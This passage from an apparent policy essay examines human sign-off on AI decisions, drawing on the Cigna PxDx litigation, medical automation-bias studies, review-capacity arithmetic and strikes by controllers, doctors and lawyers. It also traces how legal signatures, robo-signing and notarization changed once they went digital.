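Cigna customers have brought class actions in California and Connecticut. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) narrowed the California lawsuit but let it continue. Courthouse News reports that the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the customers hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the customers also lost their remaining claims after Cigna presented evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on them.

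The judge sided with the customers on the central question. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna's position, in the judge's words as quoted by Hilton, was that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge held that this contradicted the plain language of the plan.

Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. No court had yet decided whether the denials were unlawful. The 2025 ruling also depends on what these plans promised. An insurer could avoid the problem by promising less, unless a statute such as California's 2024 insurance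 law requires a clinician to decide.

### When the software is wrong

Cigna's physicians had no time to look for errors. In experiments, people who have time to look often miss them too.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results.

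| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. We can't infer from these figures how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice, because no patients were at stake and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software. Reviewers might be more careful with real patients, or less alert if errors were rarer.

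Software can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it.

Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps.

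People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A senior physician who signs off on a junior colleague's work could therefore make the same mistake.

A reviewer who agrees with a machine's wrong answer may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tried to separate these cases from errors caused by the AI. Thirteen Spanish physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, suggested diagnoses throughout, but the physicians could see them in only some of the consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians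 who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for those who couldn't. The difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, physicians who saw the wrong suggestions would have made more than two-thirds of the shared errors without them.

The assistant also helped physicians, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 percent longer. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

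### When the reviewer ignores good advice

Reviewers can also make results worse by rejecting or ignoring correct output. A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 studies of people working with AI found that the combination performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved their results, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse.

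The meta-analysis compares each human-AI team with its best member, so it doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. A better AI could improve the team's results even if the AI alone would do better still. But a hospital might then ask why it should keep the human.

The studies in that meta-analysis mostly predate current language models, but newer trials show a similar gap. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their diagnostic reasoning scores (76 percent with it, 74 percent without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

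The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describes a larger trial with a much stronger model. The trial, run in April 2026, had 101 US generalist physicians each write management plans for six cases adapted from real requests for a specialist's advice. They worked on two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The score rewarded recommendations that specialists considered appropriate and penalised harmful advice and omissions, with more weight on the errors that could do the most harm.

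Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below many AI systems working alone, because they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Many hardly used it, and when they did use it, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case.

If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did. The physicians therefore knew things the AI missed. But this result doesn't show that they were good at judging its advice, because the hypothetical combination accepts all of it. It is better evidence for having physicians contribute their own ideas than for having them approve or reject the AI's.

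The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because busy physicians write short plans, and a plan lost marks for leaving out counselling or follow-up that a physician might give without writing it down. The AI systems working alone also gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, mostly because it left out something important.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) found larger gains when physicians worked on a case before seeing any AI advice. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented cases, then saw a plan by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5 to 70.0 percent. Ratings improved in 25.5 percent of cases and worsened in 3.0 percent.

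The physicians probably still did worse than the AI. On a larger set of similar cases, even the weakest of the seven Gemini models tested followed the guidance 71.6 percent of the time on its own. Most of the study's authors work for Google, which makes the models. Over half of the physicians' cases came from hospital or specialist care, which is outside their usual work.

People and AI have worked best together where the person can easily check the AI's output. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial, physicians found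 adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients when software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4 percent without it.

Sánchez suggests that these tools help because a physician can judge the marked spot in moments. Checking a diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez's explanation is plausible but untested, and neither trial measured how the AI would have done alone.

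### When review does more harm than good

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of the AI's correct results. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first part is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. If both kinds do equal harm, review helps only if the total is below e, which means

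f < ed / (1 − e).

The table shows the highest rate of wrongful overrides at which review breaks even.

| AI error rate (e) | Reviewer catches 20% of errors | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.51% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

For example, an AI that is wrong in 1 percent of 10,000 cases makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them removes 50. But if the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1 percent of the 9,900 correct results, that adds 99 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 149.

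The limit is higher if missing an error does more harm than overriding a correct result. In cancer screening, a missed tumour can be fatal, while an unnecessary recall means worry and another test. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit is 20 times as high. At an error rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who catches half the errors could then override about 10 percent of the correct results before doing more harm than good.

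As the AI improves, a useful reviewer should disagree with it less often. If software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of its output, and a reviewer who read none of it would approve 100 percent. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

If human review adds more errors than it removes, the employer can argue on safety grounds for repealing the requirement, and patients would have good reason to agree.

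### Ways to make review work

Defenders of human review reply that badly designed review is weak evidence of what people could do under better conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that lists four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. Cigna's physicians could in principle have refused to sign a batch, but without opening a file they didn't know which claims deserved payment. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, which gave them a reason not to open the files.

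**Planted errors.** An employer or regulator can slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Unlike approval rates, the results show whether reviewers are paying attention. But a reliable estimate takes many tests. If a reviewer catches 50 out of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate probably lies between 40 and 60 percent. At one planted error a day, 100 tests take 100 working days per reviewer. Someone also has to invent realistic errors and keep them from reaching patients.

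Planting errors in the machine's work can show whether an employer needs its reviewers for more than their signatures, though it doesn't give them any new power. Physicians who catch 80 percent of the errors would have strong evidence to use in negotiations, while a catch rate of 10 percent would give their employer a reason to replace them. A company that only wants someone to blame has no reason to run the test, so the law would probably have to require it.

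Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's, as the physicians did in the Google study. This keeps them from anchoring on the AI's answer and makes any disagreement visible afterwards. It is less clear that this order improves the final result. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

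The AI must also form its view independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of language models a set of difficult cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, seeing an expert's list of possible diagnoses raised the share of runs in which they included at least three of those diagnoses from 65.8 to 93.5 percent. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it, and GPT-4o was 29.8 points less likely. Some newer models barely changed. A physician who shares an opinion before asking for the AI's may therefore take its answer as confirmation when it is only repeating what the physician said.

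Of these remedies, judging first probably gives people the most real influence, because they have to know enough to do the work themselves. The ban on engineers sealing plans prepared outside their supervision has a similar effect. Judging first is also the most expensive remedy, since the employer pays for the AI on top of nearly all the human work it paid for before. In Sweden, replacing standard double reading of mammograms with AI-supported reading cut the reading work by 44 percent without any measured loss of safety. A law requiring two radiologists for every mammogram would have made health services spend that time anyway.

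A rule can limit how many cases one person may review in a day, as US regulations already do for cervical smears. Laboratory staff who screen the smears by eye may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must recheck at least a tenth of the slides that appear normal. Congress ordered limits in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners were missing cancers.

A cap guarantees reviewers time, although they may not use it well. It also stops employers from rushing reviewers, which is their main way of cutting the cost of a signature. With a minimum of five minutes per claim, Cigna would have had to hire dozens more physicians or deny fewer claims, and it might often have chosen to pay for a test that cost a few hundred dollars. But when care can't go ahead without a signature, as with a prescription, patients would wait longer unless the hospital hired more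 staff. More time also doesn't help reviewers catch errors that nobody can detect from a single case, such as those of the sepsis model.

A law can stop employers from punishing reviewers who override the software, as California's vetoed AB 2575 would have done for health care workers. Such protection makes a refusal more credible, but it doesn't help reviewers recognise errors. People who feel freer to disagree may reject more of the AI's correct outputs.

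Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases. Protection raises the share of these errors that physicians catch from 30 to 60 percent, but it also raises the rate of wrongful overrides from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The final error rate would rise from about 0.80 to 0.90 percent. Physicians would have more influence, but patients would get slightly worse care. Patients would still be better off if the extra errors physicians caught were much more serious than the ones they added.

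**Targeted review.** Reviewers could instead concentrate on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops are evidence of how reviewers want to work, but they didn't measure which approach caught the most errors.

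Targeted review could save money and make the job more interesting, but it conflicts with rules that require a signature on every case. If reviewers look closely at only the most doubtful 5 percent, they must either sign the other 95 percent unread or let them go out unsigned. If those cases go out unsigned, reviewers lose most of their leverage, because most of the work would continue during a strike.

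### Skills that fade

None of these remedies will work for long if reviewers lose the ability to do the task without AI. The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced AI that detects growths during colonoscopy, but physicians still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 physicians, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

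The physicians may have come to depend on the prompts, but the study can't rule out other explanations. It didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also doesn't show whether the decline lasts or occurs in other kinds of work.

If the effect is real, reviewers would catch fewer of the AI's errors, so they could wrongly override fewer of its correct outputs before review did more harm than good. They would also be less useful as a backup when the AI fails, and so lose a source of leverage that doesn't depend on the law. New physicians who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

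Regular practice without AI might prevent this, but practising on real patients could put them at risk. In the colonoscopy trial, physicians found adenomas in about 14 more patients out of every 100 when they had the software. If that gain holds elsewhere, physicians would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients for every 100 they examined without it. Hospitals could instead have physicians practise on simulators or recorded examinations, and pay them for the time they spend not treating patients.

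## How many people does a sign-off rule keep essential?

A reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year can get through 12,000 cases at ten minutes each, or 6 million at 1.2 seconds each, the average time Cigna's physicians spent on a denial. Suppose a country has 60 million cases a year that require a professional's signature. It would need 5,000 reviewers at the slower speed and 10 at the faster one. If reviewers checked only a random tenth of the cases, at ten minutes each, it would need 500. In general,

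reviewers needed = cases per year × share reviewed × hours per review ÷ 2,000.

| Time per review | Every case reviewed | 10% reviewed | 1% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| One minute | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 1.2 seconds | 10 | 1 | 1, part-time |

A law can fix both the share of cases a person must review and the time each review takes. Most sign-off mandates require a signature on every case but set no minimum time, so the employer can choose almost any number in the first column. Requiring review of only a sample of cases also reduces the number of people needed. Under Utah's plan for AI prescription renewals, which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes, physicians would eventually review only about 10 percent of renewals.

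AI could also increase the number of cases by making each one cheaper. But if a case takes a professional ten minutes instead of an hour, the number of cases must rise sixfold to keep the same number of professionals busy.

### Ratios in practice

The US cap of 100 cervical smears a day is a rare case of a law that limits how fast people review as well as setting how much of the work they must review. Over an eight-hour day, it allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The cap has since been loosened for work done with software. Under FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, laboratories count a slide as half if the reviewer looks only at the areas a machine has picked out. The agency applied the same rule to a newer AI system in FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, so one person may clear 200 slides a day with it.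 At 250 working days a year, reviewing 10 million slides annually requires at least 400 people under the original count and 200 under the new one.

The evidence for the faster pace is thin. In the study behind the FDA's decision, 12 reviewers had median times of 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the slower ones caught hardly any more of the abnormal slides. But each reviewer chose their own pace, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a slow reviewer had to hurry. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, quotes the pathologist Ann Moriarty as saying that recent studies had found reviewers missing more as their workload rose. She also said machine guidance usually raised productivity by 30 to 50 percent, much less than the doubling the rule allows. She thought the original limit of 100 had no scientific basis either.

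New York has had a stricter cap of 80 slides. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) proposed raising it to 100, which would let a laboratory handle the same number of slides with a fifth fewer people.

Limits on supervision have loosened too. California let each physician supervise up to four physician assistants until January 2026, when a new law raised the limit to eight. A clinic group with 80 assistants therefore needs at least 10 supervising physicians instead of 20. Hooper Lundy's *New California Law Increases Maximum Physician-to-PA Supervision Ratio* links the change to shortages of health care workers. Physicians are hardest to replace during a shortage, but a shortage also gives legislators the most reason to require fewer of them. As of June 2021, 15 US jurisdictions did not limit how many assistants a physician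 could supervise, according to KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021).

Driverless taxis need far fewer people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. The assistants respond when a car's software requests information, rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. They have some leverage, because cars that needed help might get stuck if they all stopped work. But some of them work outside the United States, which makes it harder for them to organise. Senator Markey questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff, and his office has announced that he is drafting a law to restrict how companies use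 them.

The Cicero Institute's model bill for AI health care, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would require even fewer people. A company that runs an autonomous service would need only one physician, a medical director who oversees safety procedures and quality checks. The bill sets no ratio of physicians to patients, although the state could cap patient numbers or require physicians to review some cases during a trial period. Under the bill, holding the director's post doesn't by itself count as practising medicine in individual cases. A director who objected to a treatment would have no signature to withhold and could only resign. The company could then appoint any other physician in good standing in the state.

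### Who can withhold a signature

Having only a few signers usually doesn't give each of them more power, because far more people hold a licence than the employer needs as signers.

Suppose 100,000 people hold a licence and the work needs 80,000 of them. If more than 20,000 refuse, some of the work stops. If AI cuts the number needed to 5,000, more than 95,000 have to refuse to have that effect, and if it cuts the number to 10, at least 99,991 do. In practice, many licence holders are in the wrong specialty or live too far away to fill in, so a strike could succeed with less support. But every signer the employer no longer needs is a potential replacement for those who remain, whereas the activists on Silver's assembly line could stop a plant because nobody was there to take their place.

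A signer who refuses alone is in an even weaker position. More than three-quarters of US physicians were employed by hospitals or companies in 2024, according to the Physicians Advocacy Institute, a US physicians' group. US employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. A hospital can replace a physician who refuses to approve AI-drafted prescriptions at the required speed, and the replacement will know why the first physician was dismissed. A self-employed signer can't be dismissed, but the client can take the draft to someone else.

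When signers refuse together, a legal requirement for their work can give them considerable power. The US Constitution entitles poor defendants facing jail to a lawyer, and in the early 1980s about 100 private lawyers took most of these cases in Washington, DC. In September 1983 they stopped accepting new cases until the city paid them more. More than 1,000 other lawyers had registered for the work, but few took it on, and the city agreed to higher fees within about two weeks.

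In 1990, however, the Supreme Court held that the boycott had broken antitrust law. The lawyers were independent businesses, so their agreement counted as price-fixing. US labour law protects most private-sector employees who strike, but not independent contractors or supervisors. Whether signers can use their leverage may therefore depend on how the law classifies them.

### Two strikes

Federal employees in the United States have no right to strike, but on 3 August 1981 about 11,400 of the country's 17,272 air traffic controllers walked out, according to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*. Their union, PATCO, wanted an extra $10,000 a year for each controller, a 32-hour week and full retirement benefits after 20 years. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 11,350 didn't and lost their jobs, according to Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz in *More Than a Labor Dispute*.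 The union lost $34 million in fines and the right to represent controllers.

About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike and 900 military controllers kept the system running, and some worked 60-hour weeks. The government estimated that about 35 percent of commercial flights didn't leave at first, according to Airways. But officials and airlines had planned for a strike long before, and ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that traffic was back to 75 percent of normal within two days. The NTSB found that the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' previous schedules without compromising basic procedures. A third of the usual number of people therefore handled at least three-quarters of the airline traffic. Within four weeks, more than 45,000 people had applied to the government's training school, whose course lasted about five months or less.

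Another disadvantage for the controllers was that their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration, also certified them and wrote the safety rules, so it could decide how many controllers were enough.

South Korea's trainee doctors did better. In February 2024, more than 10,000 of them left their hospitals to protest a government plan to add 2,000 medical school places a year, a 65 percent increase. Trainees had made up around 40 percent of the physicians in general hospitals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Is a breakthrough finally in sight in Korea's longest ever doctors' strike?* (2025).

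The South Korean government ordered the striking trainee doctors back to work and threatened to suspend their licences. It also sent military doctors to hospitals and let nurses take over some of the trainees' tasks. ABC News' *South Korea will withdraw plan to suspend licenses of striking doctors* reports that the government dropped the suspensions in the summer of 2024. That December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and his military command gave the doctors 48 hours to return, the same deadline Reagan had given striking air traffic controllers. Parliament overturned martial law within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

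By then his government was already backing down. In March 2025 it offered to return admissions to 3,058 a year if the trainees and striking students came back by the end of the month (Times Higher Education, *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike*, 2025). Few accepted, but the government still reversed the increase in April. The trainees began returning that September, after 18 months (The Japan Times, 2025).

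Their victory was incomplete. Medical schools had already admitted a larger class in 2025, and the quota for 2027 is 3,548, which is 490 more than before the dispute and about a quarter of the increase Yoon wanted (The Korea Times, *Medical school admission quota rises to 3,548 for 2027 academic year*, 2026). Further increases will follow, according to Reuters (*South Korea revives plan to add medical students; doctors criticise bid*, 2026). The strike also harmed patients, and in October 2026 regional hospitals were still struggling to restore services (Lim, *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist*, 2026).

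The doctors were harder to do without than the controllers, which probably explains better than turnout why they got more. About two-thirds of all controllers joined their strike, but the US government could cut flights and train replacements fairly quickly. South Korea couldn't train physicians in a few months, and taking away 10,000 licences would have worsened the shortage that the plan was supposed to end. Yoon's fall also helped the doctors, and two cases aren't enough to separate these causes.

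In both strikes, employers needed the workers' skills. Workers whose employers needed only their signatures could probably achieve less by striking. If AI had directed the aircraft in 1981 and the law had required only a quick human approval, the third of the staff who kept working could have approved every flight. A minimum review time would prevent this, so it would protect signers' ability to strike as well as the quality of their reviews. If each case takes ten minutes, a third of the reviewers can handle only a third of the cases, or half if they work 60-hour weeks instead of 40-hour weeks.

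### Whose interests professions defend

The Korean doctors used their leverage to limit the number of future doctors. They argued that larger classes would lower the standard of training and that the extra graduates would still avoid rural hospitals and poorly paid fields such as emergency medicine. That argument has some force, because a quota controls the number of doctors but not where they work. But South Korea has fewer doctors for its population than almost any other developed country (ABC News, *South Korea orders doctors who joined protracted strike over medical school plan*), and doctors would benefit from having fewer competitors even if patients didn't. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Medical school admissions reversed to 3,058*, called the outcome a defeat for the government by "doctors' self-interest".

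People who have leverage because others need them have a reason to keep their numbers low, and the physicians had pushed for this before. The Asia Business Daily reports that the quota fell from 3,507 in 1998 to 3,058 in 2006 in response to physicians' demands, after they had opposed a reform that stopped them from dispensing the drugs they prescribed. In 2020 they refused to treat patients until the government dropped a plan for 400 more places a year.

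Pakistan's lawyers fought for a much broader cause, the reinstatement of judges removed by a military ruler. In March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf suspended the chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry, whose court had been questioning the government about people who had disappeared after arrest. Lawyers across the country boycotted the courts and marched, and in July the Supreme Court reinstated him. In November Musharraf declared a state of emergency, removed about 60 senior judges, including Chaudhry, who refused to swear a new oath or weren't invited to, and had thousands of lawyers and other opponents arrested. The lawyers kept protesting after an elected government took over and Musharraf resigned. In March 2009 they set out for Islamabad with the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif, and the government agreed to restore Chaudhry before they arrived.

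The lawyers gave up fees each time they boycotted the courts, so they weren't simply bargaining for pay, although lawyers also benefit when courts are powerful. It is less clear how much the boycotts achieved. A ruler who dislikes independent courts may not mind if they stand idle, so the marches, the opposition parties and the television coverage probably put more pressure on the government than the boycotts did. The legal profession's main contribution may have been its organisation, since it had bar associations across the country with elected leaders. A sign-off mandate could help preserve that kind of organisation, but only if it kept many lawyers in work, because a few reviewers couldn't have held mass marches like those in Lahore.

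The sociologists Terence Halliday and Lucien Karpik have compared lawyers' politics in many countries. They argue that lawyers often fight for independent courts and basic legal freedoms, such as protection from arbitrary arrest, but seldom for economic or social rights. If this is right, citizens could expect more help from lawyers against a government that jailed its critics than in a dispute over how to share the wealth that AI produces. Lawyers can also organise for narrower ends. In December 2019 a crowd of lawyers stormed a heart hospital in Lahore during a quarrel with its doctors, and several patients died.

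### People with nothing to sign

About a fifth of US workers hold a licence, but far fewer can approve or block anything. Everyone else would depend on what the signers chose to demand.

If professions mostly bargain for themselves, the signers' leverage brings other people higher prices and longer waits. Other people gain an ally if professions sometimes defend wider freedoms, but they can't direct that ally. Patients, for example, can't order physicians to start or end a strike. Patients' and physicians' interests overlap on some questions, such as a minimum time for each review, and conflict on others, such as how many physicians to train.

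Satisfying a small group is also much cheaper than satisfying a whole population. Paying 5,000 reviewers an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $1 billion, or about $17 for each of the 60 million cases. Paying $3,000 to each of roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $1 trillion. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders who depend on a few supporters tend to reward them privately, while leaders who depend on many find it cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone. A government that depended only on its 5,000 reviewers could pay them well and ignore the rest of the population.

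A law can instead give ordinary citizens a power of approval. In the United States, prosecutors can't convict someone of a serious crime at trial without a jury's agreement, unless the defendant gives up the right to one. In the 1850s, some northern juries used this power to acquit people who had helped slaves escape. But jurors serve briefly and in separate cases, so they can't easily organise. Prosecutors also seldom need them, because only about 2 percent of federal criminal defendants now go to trial. Nearly all the others plead guilty, often in return for a lighter sentence.

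## What happened to signatures and notaries when they went digital?

Most adults sign contracts, and many need a notary at some point for a deed or a power of attorney. Signing and notarization are legal formalities, steps that must be completed for an act to have legal effect. Computers began to change how people carry them out long before AI could draft a prescription, so their history shows what can happen to a required human act once technology makes it easier.

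The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *Consideration and Form* (1941) that legal formalities serve three purposes. They provide evidence of an act and its terms. They make people pause before committing. They also mark the act as legally binding, which helps a court tell an enforceable promise from a casual one. Fuller added that a formality is less needed when the circumstances of a transaction already serve the same purposes.

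Many formalities also take up other people's time, although Fuller didn't give that as a reason for having them. Most US states require two witnesses to a will, and a county office will usually record a deed only if a notary has certified the seller's signature. If software provides better evidence than a witness's memory, Fuller's account gives legislators a reason to drop the witness, but less reason to drop whatever makes people pause, since people sign electronically mainly because it's fast.

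### Signing without paper

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress passed a similar federal law, E-SIGN, in 2000. Both laws bar courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because someone signed it electronically. A typed name or a click can be a signature if the person intends it as one.

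Both laws left out wills, and E-SIGN also excludes divorce papers, court orders and foreclosure notices. Some of these exceptions have since shrunk. The Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026) lists new laws on electronic wills or estate-planning documents in Kentucky, Minnesota and New York.

UETA also lets software make contracts. *Automated transaction*, West Virginia's version of the rule, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. In 1999 a typical electronic agent was a program that reordered stock from a supplier's computer. UETA's drafters foresaw that such programs might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The rule took no work away from licensed professions, because the law had never required a licensed professional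 to review a purchase order. Where a document needs a notary, the notary still has to sign it, though UETA allows the signature to be electronic.

The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which has applied since 2016, recognises three grades of signature.

| Grade | What it takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Any electronic data a person uses to sign, such as a typed name | A court can't reject it solely because it is electronic |
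| Advanced | A link to an identifiable signer, who controls the means of signing, and a way to detect later changes | The same, but it is stronger evidence |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider | Equal to a handwritten signature |

The provider checks the signer's identity when it issues the certificate, which the signer can use for years, so one check can support thousands of signatures. Under eIDAS only individuals can sign, but a company can apply an "electronic seal" to show that a document came from it. The company's software can apply the seal without an employee approving each document.

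### Robo-signing

US foreclosure papers kept their handwritten signatures and notaries' seals, but by 2010 many of the people signing them no longer checked the contents.

In roughly half the states, a lender normally has to go to court to foreclose on a home. The lender supports its case with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the debt, usually gained by reviewing the records. A notary certifies that the employee swore to it in person. If the homeowner doesn't contest the facts, a judge can order the foreclosure without a trial.

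In June 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without verifying most of what he swore to and without a notary present. Even if he did nothing else, that left less than a minute for each. He was questioned by Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who volunteered for homeowners in Maine. The National Notary Association's *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* (2026) gives the same monthly figure as the upper end for this kind of signing. At DocX, a company in Georgia that prepared mortgage documents, employees signed other people's names. Its former president pleaded guilty in 2012 to a fraud involving more than a million documents.

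The banks maintained that the borrowers were behind on their payments, and most probably were. But courts relied on the affidavits to establish how much each borrower owed and to whom, and employees who hadn't checked couldn't vouch for either. As with Cigna's denials, a signature was still required, but the review behind it had nearly disappeared.

Signing without a proper check also took far fewer people. Assuming a proper check takes half an hour, 10,000 affidavits a month require about 30 full-time employees. The law required an affidavit in every case but set no minimum time for preparing one, so a lender could avoid nearly all of that labour and still have every affidavit signed.

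In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as lower loan balances. People who had lost their homes and filed a claim received about $1,500 each. The servicers also agreed to employ enough staff, give them reasonable time to verify documents, and stop paying incentives that encouraged haste. These terms came close to requiring a minimum review time, but they expired after three and a half years.

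### Notaries on video

A US notary needs no legal training. According to NASS's *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a page by the National Association of Secretaries of State, the notary's job is to ensure that a signature is authentic and that the signer understands the document and is acting voluntarily. The signer traditionally had to appear in the same room. In a remote online notarization, they appear by video instead:

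1. The signer shows an identity document to the camera, and software checks whether it looks genuine.
2. The signer typically answers questions drawn from public or commercial records, such as past addresses. Some states also accept a biometric check, such as facial recognition.
3. The notary joins a live video call, confirms the signer's identity, and considers whether the signer understands the document and is acting freely.
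4. The signer signs electronically while the notary watches.
5. The notary adds an electronic signature and seal in a way that reveals any later change to the document.
6. The notary enters the act in a journal and keeps a recording of the call.

Software therefore already does much of the identity check. The notary mainly watches, asks questions and refuses to proceed if something seems wrong.

Virginia authorised online notarization in 2011, followed by Montana in 2015 and Nevada and Texas in 2017. By the National Notary Association's count, 22 states had authorised it when the pandemic began. Nearly all the others then allowed some form of remote notarization as an emergency measure, and 36 states had passed laws on online notarization by August 2021, according to DLA Piper's *Remote notarization is here to stay* (2021). The National Association of Secretaries of State now counts 47 states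 and the District of Columbia with such laws.

The federal SECURE Notarization Act would let notaries in every state work online and require states to recognise each other's online notarizations. Members of Congress reintroduced it in 2025, but it was still in committee in July 2026.

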